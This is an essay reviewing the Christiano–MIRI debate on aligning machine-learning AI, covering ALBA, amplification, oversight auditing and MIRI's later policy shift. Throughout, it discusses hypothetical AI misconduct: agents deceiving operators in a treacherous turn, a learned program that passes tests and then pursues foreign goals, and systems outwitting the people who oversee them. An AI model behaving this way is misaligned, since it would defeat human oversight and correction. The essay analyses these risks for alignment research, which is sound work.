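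Some MIRI researchers thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that it is very hard to be confident that no solution exists, because such a claim covers every method anyone might think of. He added that if the problem was infeasible, people needed to know why as early as possible, since strong evidence could persuade AI developers to change course or coordinate. These arguments justify working on the problem, but they don't show that ALBA or any other method will solve it.

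### Taylor's critique and Christiano's replies

Taylor (2017) reviewed the programme in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, posted on 16 July, and mentioned not being employed at MIRI at the time. Christiano replied in the comments that the post mostly described his position correctly.

Taylor treated ALBA as a strategy for a competitive world. In a summary that Taylor called a caricature, every powerful actor has a way of gaining influence and a purpose for which it will eventually use that influence. Good actors should anticipate how bad ones will expand, then copy the method while keeping their own purpose. Taylor thought method and purpose could be separated in fully automated systems but not in people, whom power can corrupt. Taylor also doubted that most powerful interests would choose good purposes even if they could, and thought that powerful actors might coordinate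 instead of racing. Christiano denied that he had ruled out coordination, but argued that a weak actor that stands to gain from a race will stay out of any agreement without very generous terms. He saw alignment as a first line of defence alongside measures such as regulation.

The main technical complaint was that ALBA can match only those rival AIs whose power comes from learning. An AI can learn to recognise objects because someone can tell it when it is wrong. There is no comparable feedback for philosophy, and anyone who tried to give it would need a way of reasoning that their feedback does not fully explain. A rival's power might also come from a close resemblance to the human brain, evolution in one large simulated world, or a theory of reasoning that its designers understood. ALBA would not provide a way to build an equally capable, aligned version of any of these.

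Christiano had already acknowledged the limit. He replied that learning was the dominant component of powerful AI, was easier to study than the alternatives, and posed much harder safety problems. He also got stuck on learning whenever he tried to analyse evolution or brain-like designs. In the same thread he said that planning and search could be added to ALBA straightforwardly, though he was less sure about logic. His choice of priority was reasonable, but it doesn't answer the example of philosophy, because some judgements have no reliable score to learn from, whatever kind of machine makes them.

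Taylor also thought that nobody could yet analyse ALBA formally. Proving that amplification works would require a mathematical model of a human being as a reasoner with limited computing power. No existing model of that kind made a scheme like HCH work, and someone would still have to show that real people fit one that did. Taylor thought much of the difficulty arose because ALBA aligns systems that learn but relies on people who deliberate, which is a different process. Christiano was more hopeful. He expected to analyse the scheme in terms of how strongly a system optimises for something, without a full theory of limited reasoners. He wanted an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, each supported by very good evidence, rather than a formal proof. He agreed that any alignment scheme would need a better understanding of deliberation, but he preferred to find out exactly which parts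 mattered, whereas MIRI wanted a broad account of good reasoning.

Without such an analysis, Taylor argued, ALBA relied on components that would only plausibly work: amplification, "informed oversight" (giving the overseer enough insight into how an agent reached its decision), and "red teams" that search for situations in which the agent misbehaves. There was no model from which anyone could prove that they would. Christiano said he had strong intuitions that the approach was workable, and that he expected to change direction many times but not to stay stuck with arguments this weak. This was a forecast about his research, so it did not yet answer Taylor's objection.

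Taylor nevertheless agreed with much of the programme. Taylor found it useful that the programme tackled the whole alignment problem, whereas agent foundations offered a list of research questions, even though tackling the whole problem tends to produce questions that are too hard to work on. Taylor also expected Christiano's idea of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to help people oversee and correct it, to become an important tool. ALBA had greatly improved Taylor's understanding of alignment, but Taylor concluded that it was "seriously incomplete".

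Wei Dai, a long-time contributor to LessWrong, asked in the same thread how anyone could trust reasoning that contains an opaque part, such as a learned imitation of a person. Dai thought people would have to either understand why the reasoning is correct, which opacity prevents, or show that it reaches nearly the same conclusions as people deliberating in ideal conditions, which seemed impossible to test in time. Christiano answered that an aligned AI only has to be competent and keep people in control while they work out what they want. He added that people already trust a toaster or a textbook without a theory of how its maker thinks. Dai replied that people have long experience with toasters and textbooks, and that no superintelligent opponent is looking for mistakes in them. Christiano had shown that Dai's standard was too strict for ordinary life, but he had not said what evidence would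 be enough against such an opponent.

### What became of the methods

MIRI (2018) published Yudkowsky's assessment on 19 May 2018, in which he raised a broader version of the earlier objection about plausibility. He could not see one concrete setup in which all the parts worked at once, because Christiano's answer to one difficulty seemed to make others worse.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the scheme as it stood that July. The AI learns to seek short-term approval, roughly the rating from 1 to 5 that a person would give each action, and to explain its actions in as much detail as the overseer wants. The overseer audits a few randomly chosen explanations very thoroughly and severely punishes any sign of subversion. Christiano was concentrating on how to get an AI to describe arbitrary thinking in terms a person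 can follow, which was still a major open problem.

A simpler method related to these ideas came into wide use. In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which people compare pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour. A second network learns to predict which clip people prefer, and its predictions become the reward for training the AI. According to Filan, Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. Training on human feedback later helped turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. This training resembles the first step of ALBA without the amplification, and it shares the approval-directed agent's weakness, because people also reward mistakes they find convincing.

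Developers have since given AI part of the overseer's work. Models now point out errors for human raters or grade answers themselves, and the grades help to train other models. This comes closer to amplification, but nobody has established that good behaviour survives many rounds of it, as ALBA requires. In 2025, alignment researchers still thought it was difficult to supervise a system more capable than its overseer, and that it becomes more difficult as the gap widens and the system works faster and on a larger scale. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, already far exceeds human intuition in its field. Laboratory measurements can check its predictions, but there is no such test for much of the advice people might want from a more general system.

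## Align machine learning or design a principled AI: the 2017 argument and the evidence since

In January 2017, six months before reviewing Christiano's programme, Taylor explained on the IAFF why Christiano and MIRI had disagreed for so long. Christiano wanted to align "messy" AI, the kind that gradient descent or brute-force search produces. MIRI wanted to develop "principled" AI, based on a theory of reasoning that its designers understand. Taylor used "MIRI's view" to mean the views that Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares largely shared, and Soares confirmed that the post captured some of his main reasons. MIRI's newsletter linked to the post and to a second one in which Taylor explained the motives for HRAD.

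### The reasons on each side

Taylor thought both sides accepted four premises. A highly intelligent agent can have a silly goal, such as making paperclips, and a mind picked at random will have values far from human ones. Whatever their goals, advanced agents tend to gather resources and deceive their operators, which can lead to a treacherous turn. Most objectives that sound useful reach their maximum in some strange situation nobody would want. Finally, patching one such failure usually leads to another. Christiano therefore did not think messy AI was safe by default.

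MIRI's case started from the claim that people can often resolve a confusion by working out what algorithm in their own heads would produce it. Taylor's example was the philosopher Daniel Dennett's treatment of free will. People who skip this step tend to hide the problem. For instance, a neural network trained to predict mathematical facts may do well, but it handles logical uncertainty inside a black box, so its designers still don't understand the problem.

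A theory would also give people a reason to trust the AI. Minimax, the standard method of planning in a two-player game, assumes the opponent will always make the best reply. Someone could in principle have discovered it by watching their own thoughts during a game. If an AI approximates an algorithm like this, its designers can explain its choices much as they would explain their own. Without such a theory, they need a very different reason to think the AI is aligned, and MIRI's researchers found it hard to imagine one.

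Christiano believed from his experience in technical research that most problems are either solvable or impossible for a good reason. For instance, a program that learns from one set of examples has no general guarantee of doing well on examples that look clearly different, because a model that will generalise and one that won't can both fit the data. He wanted to approach alignment by proposing solutions and looking for a fundamental obstruction to each. A clear obstruction would also show which demands to relax. Taylor thought his programme looked optimistic partly because he was following this strategy.

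He also wanted to reuse whatever made AI capable, because safety researchers are a small share of the field and are unlikely to invent a better kind of AI by themselves. If gradient descent produces a competent AI by finding a network that scores well on a measure of competence, they should try using it with a measure of both competence and alignment. Besides, good reasoning might be as messy as biology. Researchers had often tried to write down idealised rules of thought, but the success of deep learning suggested that learning the rules usually works better.

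An act-based agent, which serves only a person's short-term preferences, might also not need a decision theory, since people don't have a settled one either. Taylor thought this idea was important but understood why MIRI was wary of it, because it was vague and making it precise might bring back the old confusions.

### Where the approaches might fit together

The two sides came closest to agreeing on reasoning without feedback. Taylor called a task a learning problem if people could score an answer with less than about two weeks of labour. Humans also reason about tasks that fail this test. For example, astronomers predict facts about distant galaxies that nobody can visit, so simple rules of reasoning evidently can generalise. An AI that learns such rules will have a large advantage, but a blind search for them is dangerous.

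In a comment, Taylor gave an extreme example in which researchers search for a short program that reads a lot of Internet data and outputs a strategy that does well on many test tasks. One short program simulates a universe with a terminal in it until somebody uses the terminal. The user is most likely a civilisation with its own goals. It can work out from the data what the terminal is for, and send out a strategy that passes the tests and pursues those goals afterwards. No practical search could run such a program, but the example shows that good test results and a simple program do not guarantee good goals.

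To compete, an aligned AI would need its own safe way to acquire these rules. Christiano mostly agreed, and favoured theoretical work on the problem, though of a different kind from MIRI's. Taylor considered this a great deal of progress, and suggested that theorists might find an impractically slow algorithm that learns rules of reasoning safely, and that something like ALBA might then train a fast system to match it. Taylor admitted that this picture was vague, but was still somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach. Taylor saw one likely way for it to fail, which was that finding a single good AI design may be far easier than finding a method that works on every design.

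### Christiano's recipe

In the comments, Christiano said he wanted a general recipe for using the products of a given research programme to build a benign AI that was competitive with whatever the programme would otherwise produce. One such programme was finding better neural networks and training methods and running them on larger computers. Ideally the extra resources needed would be sublinear, growing more slowly than those used by the programme itself. If they grew with the square root, for example, a project of 100 units would need 10 more, or 10%, and a project of 10,000 units would need 100 more, or 1%. Christiano didn't know whether this was possible, and he found overheads of 1,000% and 0.1% both quite plausible.

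Christiano expected some research programmes to have no such recipe, and he already had a possible obstruction in mind: an AI that builds a model of how a person judges translations, then searches for the translation that the model rates highest. He said this case could well be insurmountable, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible. But he thought that if he could show that a programme was dangerous, he could convince people to treat it with care.

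Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either side. He thought people would need to make progress in philosophy to work out their own values, and that they knew almost nothing about how to do so. He also expected aligned AI to be more complex than unaligned AI, and so to take more resources to design, maintain and defend. Dai did not expect anyone to find a fundamental obstruction, because he thought efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible designs but would take longer to build. He wanted people to pursue other ways of reducing the risk as well.

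Taylor thought even this outcome would be informative. If researchers found within ten years that the aligned version of each algorithm always lacked some source of power that the original had, and had good reasons to expect this to continue, that would be close to a fundamental obstruction. The ten years are nearly over, and researchers have not agreed on a recipe or an obstruction.

### Whether safety needs a mathematical theory

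Vanessa Kosoy, who posted as Vadim at the time, thought the choice between messy and principled AI was a false one, and that what people could prove about an algorithm mattered instead. In Kosoy's view, solving alignment would require a mathematical definition of an aligned AI and a proof that a specific algorithm met it. Kosoy would settle for a precise conjecture with a lot of evidence behind it, and for less only in extreme despair. Taylor agreed that the original question now looked like a false dichotomy, and guessed that the real disagreement was over whether to make aligned versions of general-purpose AI algorithms or to invent new ones.

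Another commenter took up Kosoy's point and argued that without a definition, researchers would not know whether they had failed until a treacherous turn. Christiano disagreed, saying that people worry about powerful AI for several specific reasons, and that if none of them applied to a system, nobody would need to worry about it.

Kosoy asked whether Christiano could imagine such a system without a mathematical theory of why it was safe. He said he could, and described a system that people expect to be intelligent only because it imitates intelligent human behaviour. Depending on whom it imitated, it might give no cause for concern, though he did not yet see how to build one that could compete. Kosoy answered that this system would be merely human, and that the more it relied on learning, the more likely it was to subtly distort the person's values. She granted that an AI sealed inside strong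 encryption, with the key far away, could be fairly safe without any theory of intelligence, but said it could not protect anyone from other, malicious AIs.

Christiano thought that being outsmarted would cause trouble only if the system was also working effectively towards inhuman goals. Kosoy replied that every AI by definition works towards some goal, and asked how Christiano would know that the goal was human. Christiano came closest to answering in his reply to the other commenter, where he agreed that a possible treacherous turn makes some informal arguments unreliable, but not all of them. He said a good argument would account for what training optimises, and rule out that anything had skilfully optimised the evidence to mislead people.

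This sets a reasonable standard for an informal argument, but Christiano did not show that anyone could meet it. His example has also become less useful. Developers first train language models to imitate human text, which resembles his proposal, but then train them further on whether their answers succeed. If a model solves problems no human has solved, its intelligence does not come only from imitating people, so that reason for trusting it no longer applies.

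### Taylor's account of the motives for HRAD

Taylor's second post came out of conversations with the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and with Soares. Taylor distinguished a system's top-level reasoning from its subsystem reasoning. The top level follows algorithms that the system's designers understand. It produces the subsystem reasoning, which the designers do not understand by default. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the top level consists of a tree search, games against itself and gradient descent. The subsystem reasoning is whatever the trained network does when it suggests a move.

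The argument for HRAD concerns "good consequentialist reasoning", which includes making plans that take months, predicting other people and gaining skills or money for later use. It also concerns pivotal acts, actions large enough to change the world's situation decisively, such as preventing anyone from building dangerous AI. Taylor set it out in five steps:

1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
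2. If AI development continues on its default path, this reasoning will not be at the top level.
3. It will therefore be in subsystems.
4. Consequentialist reasoning in a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
5. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will therefore have the wrong goals and cause a catastrophe.

HRAD was supposed to prevent the second step by finding a core of good reasoning that designers could place at the top level, though they would still have to give the system the right goal. Taylor also acknowledged that nobody had clearly argued why decision theory and MIRI's other topics were the right way to find this core. In his programme, Christiano accepted the first three steps and tried to align the subsystem. Other researchers might limit AI to tools and leave the planning to people, or hope that the algorithms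 people understand keep controlling the system, as Taylor thought they did in AlphaGo.

Cotton-Barratt doubted the first step most, because an AI might perform a pivotal act while reasoning well only within certain domains, as AlphaGo reasons about moves without any model of the physical world. He was also inclined to think that training would push a system's goal towards something reasonable, though examples like the simulated civilisation made him less sure. Taylor replied that this pressure is weak, because agents with very different final goals will behave alike while gaining resources and passing tests.

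Soares corrected the account in a comment. He thought people could build very capable systems without a theory of good reasoning, but that these would be much harder to align. People who understood good reasoning would be better able to design systems in which it "happens in transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He had not meant that good reasoning has a small core that people must understand to build a capable AI, and said he would be noticeably less worried if he believed that.

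The correction makes MIRI's position harder to test. If Soares had said that nobody could build capable AI without a theory, the success of machine learning would have refuted him. The most modest of the other arguments for HRAD is that the research will add some useful knowledge, whether or not it is the most important work. A much stronger one is that aligning AI is hopeless unless people become less confused about agency.

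### The AI that people built

The evidence strongly favours Christiano on what kind of AI would come first. The leading systems are large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and the theory that MIRI wanted played no important part in building them. They are now good at work that once seemed to require such a theory. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s, and both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

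Machines became excellent mathematicians without anyone first having to solve logical uncertainty. This supports Christiano's expectation that AI systems would learn to reason well rather than follow rules written by their designers. However, formal proof is close to an ideal learning problem in Taylor's sense, because a computer can easily check the result. Finding a proof still requires judgement about which ideas are promising, often long before any check is possible, so learned reasoning generalises further than a sceptic in 2017 might have expected. It may still not generalise to philosophy or to advice about the distant future, where no such check exists.

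These systems also fit the second and third steps of Taylor's argument. Their designers understand the training method much better than the reasoning it produces. Soares was worried about this combination, so the success of machine learning is not evidence against his view that such systems are hard to align.

### Whether anyone can align it

The closest thing to a real test of Christiano's hope for informal analysis is a developer's written case that its own models are safe. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, examined such a case in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards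 or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This counts against the hope that informal arguments would be good enough by now. An argument that rests on models' limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, and it does not meet Christiano's own standard of establishing what the training optimised. But METR reviewed only one company's report, and a better informal argument may still be possible. Kosoy's alternative is not ready either, since by her own account the theory she is working on needs much more development.

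The two positions moved little in Christiano's later exchanges with MIRI's side. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, noted in *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that many of the disagreements were still messy and that nobody had made them precise. Christiano wrote that agent foundations could resolve the central difficulties, rather than postpone them, mainly if people planned to avoid large-scale machine learning altogether. A defender of MIRI replied that Soares expected an aligned AI, if anyone managed to build one, to combine ordinary machine learning for narrow jobs with parts that looked quite different. Today's systems do not contradict this forecast, because it was only about aligned ones.

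In a 2022 exchange, the researcher John Wentworth argued that similar bottlenecks recur in work on alignment. Christiano, who had by then founded the Alignment Research Center, did not yet see such a bottleneck in a case that worried Soares, in which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise much further than its alignment. He wanted concrete examples of how particular approaches would fail. Wentworth had objected that relying on such examples would favour strategies that ignore dangers nobody has thought of. Christiano attributed the objection to a misunderstanding of what he meant by "concrete". The worry is still serious for any search for obstructions, since researchers may fail to find one only because they have not imagined it.

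### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI did not complete the theory. From 2017 to 2020 it focused mainly on new, engineering-heavy research projects, which Soares wrote in December 2020 had largely failed. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Bourgon said that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time, while the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting alignment at all. At least one colleague dissented in the same announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength.

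The change ended the Agent Foundations team, as Abram Demski reported that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). MIRI's end-of-year update (2024) described several new teams for the new strategy. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would align advanced AI soon enough, whether messy or principled. It had not adopted Christiano's view that messy AI could be aligned. Still, the closure counts against the practical case for agent foundations, which depended on finding useful theory before capable AI arrived.

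Some of the people involved still defend the work. In the discussion of the fundraiser that MIRI (2025) held the following year, an employee speaking personally called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Kosoy still builds mathematical theories of safe AI and argued for them in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*. She hopes people will one day build superintelligent AI on a theory she calls computational superimitation, but only once it is much more developed and researchers have thoroughly tested its assumptions.

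Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training cannot reliably give an AI the goals its makers want. They compared training to natural selection, which did not make humans care about spreading their genes. Christiano had earlier suggested that selective breeding was a better comparison, because breeders choose the traits they want, as AI developers try to do. One reader complained that the book and its online resources contained no answer to this. Breeding does seem closer to how developers train AI, but no breeder has had to deal with an animal that understood the breeding programme and could plan around it.

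MIRI's campaign for a halt depends partly on the old disagreement. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) pointed out that a treaty is more likely if technical experts support it. Many already accept that the risk is real, but MIRI also has to persuade them that an indefinite worldwide halt is a better plan than trying hard to align the AI that people are building.
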